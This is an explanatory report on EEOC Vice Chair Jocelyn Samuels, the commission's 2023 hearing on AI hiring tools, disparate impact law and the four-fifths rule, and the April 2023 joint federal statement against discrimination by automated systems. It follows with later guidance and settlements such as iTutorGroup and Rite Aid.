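# Jocelyn Samuels and the April 2023 joint federal statement on automated systems

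## The law and the EEOC's work on hiring software before April 2023

Jocelyn Samuels is an American civil rights lawyer who was vice chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from January 2021 to January 2025. The EEOC, which normally has five members, is the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. On 25 April 2023 the heads of the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement. They pledged to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems, which they defined as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows or help people complete tasks or make decisions. Charlotte Burrows, the EEOC's chair, signed the statement for the agency, and Samuels did not. By then the EEOC had been looking at hiring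 software for about seven years, and Samuels had given her view of the law at a public hearing and at a conference of personnel managers.

### Samuels and the powers of a vice chair

Before joining the commission, Samuels served in the Obama administration as acting head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and then as director of the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services. Earlier she had been a policy attorney at the EEOC and labor counsel to Senator Ted Kennedy. President Trump nominated her in March 2020, and she took office on 14 October, according to the EEOC (2020). In January 2021 President Biden made Burrows chair and Samuels vice chair, as the EEOC (2021) announced. The Senate later confirmed Samuels for a second term ending in 2026.

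The title of vice chair adds little power. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–4*, the president designates the chair and vice chair from among the members, and the chair runs the agency's administrative operations and appoints most of its staff. According to the EEOC's *The Commission*, all the members share equally in developing and approving policy, may individually issue charges of discrimination, and vote on some lawsuits. The vice chair also acts as chair when the chair is absent or incapacitated or the office is vacant, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vice Chair's functions* (2020).

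The commission's party balance also mattered. Burrows and Samuels were Democrats, and Republicans held the majority until at least July 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jocelyn Samuels to Be Nominated for New Five-Year EEOC Term* (2021). In January 2023 the commission had four sitting members, two from each party, so any action that required a majority needed votes from both parties. The chair had more freedom to issue technical assistance documents, which explain how existing law applies and create no new legal duties.

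### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Using a hiring tool can violate it in two ways.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. The worker has to prove the motive. If the employer gives a lawful reason for its decision, the worker must persuade the court that the trait was still behind it. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gave an old-fashioned example at the EEOC's January 2023 hearing, according to the transcript, *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). As a young lawyer, she had worked on a suit against a temporary employment agency that sent only white workers to customers who asked for them. Software could now pick up the same preference from a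 customer's past choices without anyone stating it.

Kim argued in her written statement, *Testimony of Pauline Kim* (2023), that a model can discriminate even if it never receives data on race or sex, because an employer can get the same result from proxy variables, which are neutral-looking facts that track a protected trait. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told the hearing about a lawyer's audit of a hiring system in which the two variables that counted most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Kim also argued that a blanket ban on using protected traits would be counterproductive, since nobody can audit a tool for racial bias without data on race.

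Disparate impact requires no motive. It is the use of a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately excludes a protected group and that the employer cannot justify. A case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a hiring practice has the disproportionate effect. She must identify the component responsible, unless the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis.
2. The burden moves to the employer, which must show that the practice is "job related and consistent with business necessity".
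3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

Congress wrote the employer's defense into the statute in 1991 without explaining it, so lawyers turn to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which describe how to validate a test, or show that it measures something the job requires. Kim saw problems for AI at both of the later steps. A system that mines data for patterns may find variables that strongly predict the chosen outcome but have no clear connection with the work. A worker looking for a less discriminatory alternative faces a potentially infinite number of models that the employer might have used.

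### The four-fifths rule

The 1978 Guidelines contain a rule of thumb for the first step. A selection method deserves a closer look if one group's selection rate, divided by the rate of the group that did best, is below 0.80. In an invented example, a résumé screen passes 50% of men and 35% of women. The ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the screen deserves a closer look.

Now suppose that 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 5,000 of the men and 4,200 of the women pass. The ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, and the rule does not flag the tool. Yet the gap of 8 percentage points is far too big to be luck. The overall pass rate is 46%, so if men and women really had the same chance of passing, the standard error of the gap (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce) would be

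√(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 of a percentage point. The observed gap is about 11 times that. Small numbers produce the opposite mistake. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.70 and the rule flags the tool, although the gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

So a ratio above 0.80 is poor evidence that a tool is lawful, yet companies had relied on it heavily. At the January 2023 hearing, Burrows complained that employers and the vendors that sell or run selection tools were treating the four-fifths rule as the whole test. Kim replied that the rule was meant to guide federal agencies' enforcement and that courts do not use it to decide liability. Manish Raghavan, an MIT computer scientist who had interviewed developers of these tools, said they ran the four-fifths calculation on past data before releasing a model and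 rebuilt the model if it failed. A model that passes this check can still fail in use, because new applicants may not resemble past ones. Raghavan did see one benefit in the rule, since it pushed firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups.

### From big data to algorithmic fairness, 2016 to 2022

The EEOC held its first public meeting on big data in the workplace in 2016, under Jenny Yang, then its chair. In 2021 it trained its systemic investigators, who look into patterns of discrimination, on the use of AI in employment. On 28 October that year, Burrows launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness, warning that the new tools must not become "a high-tech pathway to discrimination". The EEOC (2021) said it planned to set up an internal working group, hold listening sessions, gather information on how companies design and use hiring technology, identify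 promising practices, and issue technical assistance.

The first technical assistance document, on the Americans with Disabilities Act, appeared on 12 May 2022, according to the payroll company Inova Payroll. Disability law was a natural place to start because it depends on the individual applicant, and comparing group pass rates is of little use. Kim singled out the document's advice on individualized assessment and reasonable accommodation, meaning a change in the process that lets a disabled person compete fairly. Gary Friedman, a lawyer for employers, later told the commissioners about a client that scored applicants for compliance jobs with a 45-minute online test of research and writing. An excellent researcher with an anxiety disorder might do badly under the time limit, and Friedman wanted the EEOC to explain how an employer should accommodate such a person before making an offer.

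Kim said the chair issued the May 2022 document. Samuels discussed the wider initiative that month in a podcast interview with Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers.

On 13 September 2022 Burrows held a virtual roundtable with Yang, who by then ran the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which polices discrimination by federal contractors. The outside participants came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the worker group Coworker.org, BBB National Programs and a law firm. The EEOC (2022) reported that they discussed résumé-scanning algorithms, video interviews, job advertisements aimed at particular groups, and data sets in which some groups appear too often or too rarely. Several speakers wanted employers to understand how their tools reached decisions and to deal with bias before using the tools.

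Nine days later the commissioners disagreed about how the public should comment on the agency's work, a question that would come up again with AI. At a session on the EEOC's next strategic enforcement plan, Commissioner Andrea Lucas moved to publish the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite comments there. Samuels called the motion "at best premature". She thought the EEOC's website might be enough and doubted that many people outside the legal profession read the Register, according to the EEOC's transcript (2022). Burrows worried about the expense, which Commissioner Janet Dhillon put at about $522 a page, but offered to publish in both places. The draft appeared in the Register in January 2023 with AI among its priorities, according to SHRM's *EEOC Solicits Recommendations to Curb AI-Driven Discrimination* (2023).

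### The hearing of 31 January 2023

Burrows opened the hearing by saying that some 83% of employers, and 99% of Fortune 500 companies, used some form of automated tool in hiring, as quoted in GBH's *AI can lead to employment discrimination* (2023). She also cited a survey in which nearly one in four medium-sized employers reported using automation or AI. The survey figure is much lower, presumably because "some form of automated tool" includes a lot of simple software.

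Samuels spoke next, for about four minutes. She credited Yang and former commissioner Victoria Lipnic with foresight for the 2016 meeting, and thanked Commissioner Keith Sonderling for his work on the subject. She said that the EEOC supported innovation and that AI might improve efficiency, precision and even fairness in employment decisions. But she said employers had to get those benefits within the law, without perpetuating historical discrimination or inadvertently shutting people out. She thought this required no new legal theory and said that "the concepts and legal standards are familiar". She gave the example of disparate impact, under which an employer whose criterion disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the criterion is job related and consistent with business necessity. She considered much of the 1978 Guidelines still useful for showing this.

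Having said that the standards were familiar, she went on to say that the commission had "a lot to learn" about applying them. She put these questions to the witnesses:

- How can employers ensure that training data are unbiased and representative?
- Whatever the data, how can anyone track whether an algorithm works without discriminating once it is in use?
- How can vendors and employers build non-discrimination into the design and use of a system together?
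- How should the commission evaluate systems that draw on so much data, and so many inferences, that even their designers cannot explain them?
- Should different considerations apply to recruitment, screening and the monitoring of employees?

She called the day "a down payment on this continuing discussion". The two halves of her statement are in tension, and Kim's testimony reflected the same tension. Kim agreed that Title VII covers these tools, but thought that a doctrine built around human decision-makers left gaps the EEOC should fill.

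Samuels's first question concerned one of the gaps. She asked whether a statistical correlation is enough to justify a tool. Kim answered that the Guidelines are ambiguous, and that some people read them as accepting any robust correlation with a job outcome, even if nobody knows why it holds. She feared that such a correlation could hide a proxy. For instance, a model that favors applicants likely to stay for years without a break may be marking down women of childbearing age and people with disabilities. Ajunwa's account later in the day supports Kim's view that the Guidelines are ambiguous, since Ajunwa read them as accepting a significant correlation with important elements of job performance as one form of proof.

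Samuels then asked how vendors audit their products. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had once worked with a vendor. In his experience, vendors test only for what official guidelines mention, because a record of further tests could be used against them in court. He said developers often want to test more, but managers tell them not to. This was his impression, though Raghavan had heard much the same from the developers he interviewed. If they are right, the wording of EEOC guidance strongly affects what companies learn about their own tools.

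Testing also requires data on race and sex, and Samuels asked whether collecting more of it was too risky. ReNika Moore of the ACLU thought collecting it was critical, because systems can infer race from information such as zip codes even when nobody supplies it. Kim added that using such data to find and remove bias is lawful as long as decisions about individual workers are not based on it. Lucas was less comfortable. She pointed out that when companies check a round of layoffs for bias, the people who examine the demographics are separate from the people who choose whom to dismiss, and that building demographics into an algorithm might merge the two roles. Kim conceded that there was a gray area where protected traits help shape the predictions themselves.

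Samuels also asked about the products employers buy and the alternatives available to them. Nancy Tippins, an industrial psychologist, told her that validating a test for one job does not show that it is valid for another, so an employer using an off-the-shelf product needs new evidence for its own jobs. Samuels suspected that vendors were not providing it. "Some do, some don't," Tippins replied. Raghavan explained how a developer can search for a less discriminatory alternative. One model might have 90% accuracy and large gaps between groups, while another has 89.5% accuracy and much smaller gaps. Standard training picks the first because it optimizes only for accuracy, but a developer can instruct the software to weigh the gaps as well. This may make the third step of a disparate impact case easier to prove than Kim had feared, at least for someone with access to the model.

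The first step looked harder. Samuels asked Adam Klein, a lawyer for workers, how the duty to identify the responsible component applies to a formula with thousands of inputs. Klein called it a very challenging problem, especially when the AI is only one part of a longer hiring process. She asked Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, whether applicants could have a right to human review without employers losing the efficiency they were paying for. Scherer did not think so, but he defended trading efficiency for human review.

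The two Republican commissioners objected to the witness list. Sonderling said that none of the 12 witnesses had ever designed, sold, bought or had to implement a workplace AI program, and that only two spoke for employer organizations. He called this "a disservice to the public" because accusations against vendors would go unanswered. He also demanded that any further EEOC action on AI go through a robust public comment period, "unlike the last time", evidently a reference to the disability document of May 2022. Lucas agreed that vendors should have been there. She said the commission had to deal with them directly if they were as much a part of the problem as some witnesses argued. She asked Kim whether a vendor could count as an "employment agency", which Title VII covers separately from employers, and Kim thought that some could.

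Sonderling's complaint about the witness list was fair, though overstated, since Venkatasubramanian had worked with a vendor. The commission heard about vendors' practices almost entirely from academics and advocates, and vendors could have confirmed or denied those accounts. Burrows kept the record open for written comments for 15 days, well short of the formal process Sonderling wanted.

Klein made the proposal closest to what happened in April. He urged the EEOC to form a "cross-agency coalition" with the Justice Department, the Labor Department's contract compliance office, the FTC and the White House science office, and to gather experts who understood how the technology worked in practice. He told Sonderling that rejected applicants would never come to his firm complaining of an algorithm, because they had no way of knowing that one had assessed them, so the government would have to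 look for cases itself. The Justice Department and the FTC were among the agencies that signed the joint statement 12 weeks later. Nothing in the hearing record shows that Klein's testimony prompted it.

### Samuels at the SHRM conference

On 28 February 2023 Samuels spoke in Washington at an employment law conference run by SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management. This time her audience was people who buy and use hiring tools, and she was reassuring at first. She appreciated that software let an employer consider thousands of applicants. "Technology is not the villain," she said, in remarks reported by SHRM, as long as employers used it without violating the discrimination laws. She said they could expect "a lot more" from the EEOC on AI over the next couple of years.

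She was blunter about the four-fifths rule, calling it "just a rule of thumb" and saying that meeting it "doesn't mean that you're off the hook". The hypothetical screen that passed 50% of men and 42% of women would meet the rule, since 42 is 84% of 50, but in her view an employer using it could still be liable. She also advised employers to tell applicants when AI would assess them, so that people with disabilities could ask for an accommodation in time.

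The same article mentions, in the reporter's own words, that the EEOC, the FTC and the Justice Department were looking for ways to keep AI tools from discriminating. This shows that the three agencies' cooperation was public knowledge two months before the joint statement, but it is not evidence that Samuels announced the cooperation or was involved in it.

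## The statement of 25 April 2023 and the EEOC's part in it

Four officials issued the joint statement and presented it to reporters at a virtual press event. They were Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Kristen Clarke, assistant attorney general for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; Charlotte Burrows, chair of the EEOC; and Lina Khan, chair of the FTC. Much of the three-page statement lists things the four agencies had already done.

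### The definition and the central claim

Chopra, Clarke and colleagues began *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* by arguing that innovation and compliance with the law can go together and bring people more opportunities and cheaper products. They were wary of the term AI and wrote of automated systems "sometimes marketed as" artificial intelligence.

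The statement defines an automated system as software that automates work or helps people with it, which includes very simple tools. The law firm Manatt pointed out in *AI Has Captured the Attention of the U.S. Public—and Federal Enforcers* that the definition could include a program that generates reports from preset keywords. The definition also includes software that only helps people decide, so Manatt's description of the statement as covering technology that automates a decision without human intervention is too narrow. The definition covers software that scores applicants for a recruiter to see before choosing whom to call, as well as a filter that rejects résumés by itself.

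The statement's central claim is that existing legal authorities apply to these systems "just as they apply to other practices". Samuels had taken much the same view in January, when she called the legal standards familiar. The claim settles that the law applies, but not how it applies. For instance, the officials did not address the question Samuels had asked Pauline Kim at the hearing, whether a statistical correlation is enough to justify a hiring tool.

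### What each agency cited

The CFPB supervises financial companies and enforces the federal consumer finance laws. It cited a May 2022 circular about lenders whose models are too complex to explain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns an applicant down to give specific reasons. According to the circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a lender cannot satisfy this duty by telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It must name the main factors it actually scored, such as the age of her car, even if she cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness. A lender therefore may not use a complex model if it then cannot give accurate reasons. Some lenders apply a second method afterwards to explain a model's output, but these explanations are approximations, and the lender must be able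 to check that they are accurate. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025.

Title VII contains no comparable duty to explain a rejection, and Adam Klein, the workers' lawyer, had told the EEOC in January that rejected applicants do not even know that an algorithm assessed them.

The Civil Rights Division enforces constitutional provisions and federal statutes against discrimination in housing, lending, employment, education, voting and criminal justice. It cited a statement of interest, a filing that gives a court the government's view of the law in a lawsuit between other parties. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black rental applicants, had sued SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, arguing that its scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. They said the software counted credit history and debts unrelated to renting but ignored the housing vouchers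 that made applicants like them more likely to pay.

SafeRent and its co-defendant asked the court to dismiss the case. On 9 January 2023, the Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a response addressing what a plaintiff must allege to begin a disparate impact case under the Fair Housing Act and whether the act covers screening companies as well as landlords. On 26 July, three months after the joint statement, the court held that the act did cover SafeRent and let the fair housing claims proceed, according to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023). In January, Commissioner Andrea Lucas had asked a similar question about hiring vendors. The ruling does not settle that question, because Title VII is a different statute with different wording.

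The EEOC's paragraph lists the traits that its laws protect. Besides the five in Title VII, these are disability, genetic information and, for people aged 40 or older, age. The paragraph treats sexual orientation, gender identity and pregnancy as part of sex. It describes the laws as binding employers, unions and employment agencies. It does not list vendors among them, although elsewhere in the statement the four officials promised to monitor how companies develop and use automated systems. The paragraph refers to the EEOC's "enforcement activities" on AI without naming a case. It cites only the disability guidance of May 2022, so in April 2023 the agency had no AI guidance on race or sex discrimination to refer to.

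The FTC polices deceptive and unfair business practices and unfair methods of competition. It had the longest list of earlier actions, but few of them dealt with discrimination by automated systems. The report it cited, which it sent to Congress in June 2022 after a 4–1 vote, was about content moderation. Congress had asked whether AI could help find and remove scams, fake reviews, hate crimes and other online harms. The FTC advised "great caution" because detection tools relied on unrepresentative data, missed new kinds of material, and encouraged companies to collect more personal information. These warnings are relevant to AI in general, but they are only indirect evidence about hiring or credit.

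Mintz's *The FTC Is Lurking* summarizes the FTC's warnings to companies, which were blog posts by its staff. In April 2021 Elisa Jillson wrote that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could violate the FTC Act. In February 2023 Michael Atleson told advertisers not to exaggerate what their AI products could do, and in March he advised developers to consider how a tool could foreseeably be used for fraud before releasing it.

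The harshest measure in the statement is the FTC's practice of ordering companies to destroy algorithms. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement. A company that collected data illegally must delete the models it trained on the data as well as the data themselves, so that it keeps no profit from the violation. The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, according to Mintz, and the joint statement links to two later cases:

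- Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, agreed in 2021 to delete models it had built from its users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition automatically for most users and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to delete models built from children's personal information in 2022.

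Both cases were about privacy and consent, so neither shows that the FTC would order a company to destroy a hiring model because it discriminated. The text also links to a statement by Khan and two other FTC commissioners about Passport Auto Group, a car dealer. That case did involve race, as Manatt described it as being about higher borrowing costs for Black and Latino car buyers.

### Data, opacity, and design and use

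The officials next traced discrimination by automated systems to three sources. They gave no examples from hiring, so the examples here are invented.

The first source is data, which may represent some groups poorly, contain errors, or record past bias. A system may also find correlations between its data and a protected trait. Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on its managers' past performance ratings, and the managers had rated Black employees lower than white employees who did equally good work. The screener will learn to rank applicants higher if they resemble the highly rated employees. Deleting race from the data may not help much, because home address or college can serve as a proxy.

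The second is opacity. Many systems are "black boxes" whose workings most people, sometimes including the developer, cannot follow. For example, software might score a recorded interview at 41 out of 100 and show the recruiter only the number. The applicant suspects that her accent lowered the score, but neither she nor the recruiter can check, and the vendor may not be able to either. Opacity makes bias hard to find, and so makes the first step of a disparate impact case harder, but unlike bad data it does not produce a biased score by itself.

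The third problem is design and use. A developer may not understand where customers will use the system, or may misunderstand its users or the practice it replaces. For example, a vendor might design a timed typing game for call centers, and a hospital might buy it to choose records clerks, whose work depends on accuracy and hardly at all on speed. An applicant with arthritis could then do badly and lose a job she could have done well. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC, CFPB, DOJ, and EEOC Pledge Increased Focus on Discrimination in AI* described this problem as the reuse of a system for a purpose its designers did not intend. The joint statement's wording also covers systems that are used as intended but rest on flawed assumptions, as the game would if call centers themselves cared little about speed.

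### Legal status and a changed title

The officials ended by promising to monitor automated systems and to "vigorously use our collective authorities" whether a violation involved traditional means or advanced technology. Under this pledge is a note that takes away any legal force the text might seem to have. According to the note, the document:

- is for information only and gives no technical assistance on how to comply with the law;
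- is not final agency action and has no immediate and direct legal effect;
- creates no new rights or obligations and is not enforceable.

A rejected applicant therefore could not sue an employer for ignoring the statement. A company would also have had trouble challenging it in court, because courts generally review only final agency action. The statutes it describes remained binding. Under the first item on the list, the statement ranks one step below the EEOC's disability guidance, which was a technical assistance document.

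A copy of the statement archived from the EEOC's website in January 2025 (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) has a different title, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, which continues with equal opportunity laws "in Automated Systems". This title omits the original's words "discrimination" and "bias", but the four names, the body text and the closing note are the same. Among the few other differences, a web link leads to the EEOC's instructions for filing a charge instead of a page for young workers. The FTC's and Justice Department's copies, also by Chopra and colleagues, have the original title.

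No source explains the change. The EEOC most likely took the heading from the expanded statement that nine agencies issued in April 2024, since the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) has that title. The text under the heading is still the 2023 version, which has four signatories and cites one EEOC document. The 2024 version has ten signatories and cites two.

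### Burrows and the other three officials

Burrows was the mildest of the four that day. She said the agencies had come together to make clear that the use of AI "must be consistent with federal laws". In remarks the Justice Department published, she promised to raise awareness, help educate employers, vendors and workers, and use the EEOC's enforcement powers "where necessary". She repeated her 2021 warning about a "high-tech pathway to discrimination" in the same remarks. She also told reporters that the EEOC was working with other agencies to strengthen the regulatory focus on AI tools in employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC, Agency Partners Commit to Focus on Fighting AI-Based Bias* (2023).

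Clarke said her division stood ready "to hold accountable those entities that fail to address the discriminatory outcomes", and she named social media platforms, banks, landlords and employers among them. She also called this "an all hands on deck moment".

Khan went well beyond discrimination to talk about fraud and competition, which have no equivalent in the EEOC's work. She said that AI tools could "turbocharge fraud" and that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". O'Brien (2023) reported in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’* that, at the press event, she said a handful of powerful firms controlled the data, cloud services and computing power that smaller AI companies needed. She added that established firms might be tempted to crush or absorb new rivals.

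Chopra gave the fullest argument, in *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*. He cited an analysis of 2 million mortgage applications that found algorithms were 80% more likely to deny Black families than white families with similar finances. Mortgage companies had replied that the researchers lacked some of the data the algorithms used, and the missing data could explain part of the gap. Chopra answered that the companies had "illuminate[d] the problem", which was that outsiders could not see how the decisions were made. He promised rules on automated home valuations and said that digital advertising could also expose financial firms to liability.

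To get around the secrecy, the CFPB was also inviting engineers and data scientists to report discrimination by their employers' algorithms, and its experts would review the tips, according to the CFPB (2023). Burrows announced nothing similar for hiring software.

### Samuels and the question of a vote

Samuels did not sign the joint statement, but this does not suggest that she disagreed with it. Only the head of each agency signed, and none of Khan's fellow commissioners did either. The Justice Department and CFPB press releases quote only the four signatories. A search found no comment by Samuels on the statement. Her remarks in January and February 2023 are consistent with its central claim, but she made them before it was issued, so they are not an endorsement of it.

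There is also no record of a vote by the EEOC's members. Neither the statement nor the other three agencies' press releases mention one, whereas the FTC's announcement of its 2022 report gave the vote count. *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the EEOC's disability guidance, is marked "issued upon approval of the Chair". The joint statement has no such line, but Burrows probably acted on her own authority again. A majority would have been harder to get because the commission was evenly split between the parties, and she hardly needed one for a document that disclaimed any legal effect. If she did act on her own authority, Samuels had no formal part in approving the statement.

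### Reception

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed the statement the same day. The group had been urging agencies to use their existing powers against harmful algorithms. In *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws on Entities* (2023), EPIC praised the broad definition for replacing "marketing-heavy words like AI".

Others stressed that little was new. American Banker noted that the agencies had issued no new regulatory guidance and were citing concerns they had raised before. Proskauer's *EEOC, FTC, and Other Federal Agencies Release Joint Statement on Confronting Bias* (2023) told employers that the law had not changed, but that the statement gave "a glimpse into priority enforcement areas". The statement's text supports this view, since every action it cites predates it and its closing note rules out new obligations.

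Several lawyers thought the agencies' cooperation was the new element. Kelley Drye saw the agencies approaching AI enforcement "in a methodical and coordinated manner". Manatt found it unusual for the leaders of such different agencies to present a united front, though it acknowledged that some people might see "a small public relations ploy". Mayer Brown's *US FTC, DOJ, EEOC, and CFPB Release Joint Statement on AI, Discrimination* (2023) describes the statement as part of a "whole-of-government approach" that also included the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. David Fortney, a management-side employment lawyer quoted in Outten & Golden's *Employer Takeaways As Agencies Team Up To Regulate AI* (2023), went furthest, saying the agencies were "beyond doubling down" and were using their existing tools aggressively.

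The text only modestly supports these predictions. The officials pledged to use their "collective authorities", and Clarke and Chopra both spoke of working with partner agencies. But the agencies announced no joint investigation, no arrangement for sharing complaints or technical staff, and no timetable. Fortney's word "aggressively" describes the FTC's deletion orders better than anything in the EEOC's paragraph.

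The statement could still affect employers through their lawyers' advice. Proskauer told employers to test and validate their systems regularly, and Kelley Drye told companies to watch outcomes for discriminatory impact and control for bias in training data. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had told the EEOC in January that vendors test only for what official guidelines mention. If he was right, such general advice would change less than a document that specified which tests to run, and the officials had expressly declined to provide one.

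## What the agencies did and what Samuels advised, May 2023 to January 2025

On 18 May 2023, 23 days after the joint statement, the EEOC published the guidance on race and sex discrimination that it had lacked in April. The EEOC (2023) said the new document built on its disability guidance and on "a joint agency pledge". The pledge probably did not prompt the work. According to the document's footnotes, EEOC staff were checking web pages for it on 13 April, 12 days before the four officials issued their statement.

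### The Title VII document of May 2023

The EEOC issued *Select Issues* (2023), a technical assistance document, with the chair's approval. The full commission does not vote on such documents, as the law firm Littler pointed out, so Samuels had no formal say in it.

The EEOC advised only on the first step of a disparate impact case, whether a tool disproportionately excludes a protected group. It did not cover disparate treatment, the other discrimination statutes, or whether a tool validly measures something the job requires. Samuels's January question about statistical correlations therefore still had no official answer.

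The EEOC advised that under the 1978 Guidelines, a tool counts as a "selection procedure" if an employer uses it to make or inform decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal, so the Guidelines cover even a score that a recruiter only consults. The employer can check the tool like any other test, by comparing the selection rates of different groups. The EEOC included groups defined by a combination of traits, such as Asian women. A tool might select women overall and Asian applicants overall at ordinary rates and still reject a disproportionate number of Asian women.

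The EEOC gave the example of a personality test that 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants pass, which fails the four-fifths rule. But it gave two reasons why meeting the rule does not prove that a tool is lawful. Smaller differences can matter when an employer makes a large number of selections. An employer may also have discouraged some people from applying. If a company has a reputation for turning Black applicants away, only a few very well-qualified ones may apply, and their pass rate will be misleadingly high.

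Courts had already taken this view. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that compliance with the four-fifths rule proves the absence of adverse impact, and in 2014 another declined to use the rule for a test with a large sample. The EEOC warned that it "might not" accept compliance as sufficient when a worker files a charge, and Samuels had told personnel managers much the same in February. The agency suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard such as statistical significance. This suggestion may have been the most useful part of the document for vendors that test only for what official guidelines mention.

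The EEOC said that employers are responsible "in many cases" for the tools they get from vendors. An employer that administers a discriminatory test may be liable even if an outside company designed it. It may also be liable for the actions of a vendor it has authorized to act on its behalf. The EEOC advised employers to ask vendors, at a minimum, whether they had checked for substantially lower selection rates in any protected group. If the vendor's assurances turned out to be wrong, the employer could still be liable. The EEOC did not address whether the vendor could be liable too.

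In the last answer, the EEOC said that an employer that finds an adverse impact while developing a tool can change the tool or choose another. It added that development may produce several comparably effective algorithms, so an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory one that it had considered. This could discourage developers from looking for alternatives, because a developer that never looks has not considered any, and a rejected applicant without access to the model would struggle to find one herself.

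### The enforcement plan for 2024–2028

Burrows also asked all EEOC personnel to attend training in May 2023 on how front-line staff could spot AI-related issues, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024). In September the agency released its enforcement plan for fiscal years 2024 to 2028. By then the Senate had confirmed a third Democratic commissioner, which ended the partisan deadlock. The final plan largely followed the January 2023 draft, according to an article on Mondaq, so the decision to make AI a priority came before the joint statement. The plan also needed the commission's approval, which gave Samuels a formal role she did not have in the May document. Her chief of staff was among those who supported the drafting group.

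The EEOC (2024) put AI under two of its six priorities. Under recruitment and hiring, it promised to focus on:

- technology, including AI and machine learning, that employers use to target job advertisements, recruit applicants, or make or assist in hiring decisions, where it intentionally excludes or adversely affects protected groups;
- screening tools or requirements with a disproportionate effect on a protected group, including those that rely on AI or other automated systems.

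It listed technology-related discrimination more broadly under emerging issues, including the use of automated tools to manage production and performance, so the second entry covers people who already have jobs.

Under the plan, staff were to give priority to potentially meritorious charges that raised its priority issues, and the general counsel was to favor such cases when choosing lawsuits. The plan names the Justice and Labor departments as partners for work with other federal agencies, but not the FTC or the CFPB. The EEOC had worked with Justice and Labor for decades, so the new alliance of April 2023 had little influence on this part of the plan.

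### iTutorGroup, Rite Aid and SafeRent

Three cases settled after the joint statement. Two had begun before it, and the third concerned conduct that had stopped by 2020. No two of the four agencies acted together in any of these cases.

The EEOC (2022) sued iTutorGroup, three linked companies that taught English online to students in China and hired tutors in the United States, on 5 May 2022, almost a year before the joint statement. It alleged that in 2020 the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. According to HR Dive, the complaint described a woman who was rejected immediately when she applied with her real birth date, but was offered an interview after she sent the same application about a day later with a more recent birth date. Few applicants would think to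 try this, which supports Adam Klein's warning that rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

The parties filed their settlement in court on 9 August 2023. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 applicants. It also agreed to provide training for the people who hire tutors, adopt a new anti-discrimination policy, stop asking applicants for their birth dates, and be monitored for at least five years (EEOC, 2023). The company had stopped hiring in the United States, but if it resumed, it would have to invite the rejected applicants to interview.

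Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called this the agency's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. AI is a generous label for the alleged filter, which was a fixed age limit that a programmer can write in one line. It amounted to disparate treatment under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Seyfarth Shaw placed the case within the EEOC's wider scrutiny of hiring technology, including non-AI technology. The filter fits the joint statement's broad definition of an automated system, but the case did not test any of the hard questions from the January hearing, such as how to prove disparate impact when a formula has thousands of inputs.

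The FTC filed its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid on 19 December 2023. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches. It flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country, and it matched some customers with people added to the database after incidents thousands of miles away. Employees acting on these alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police.

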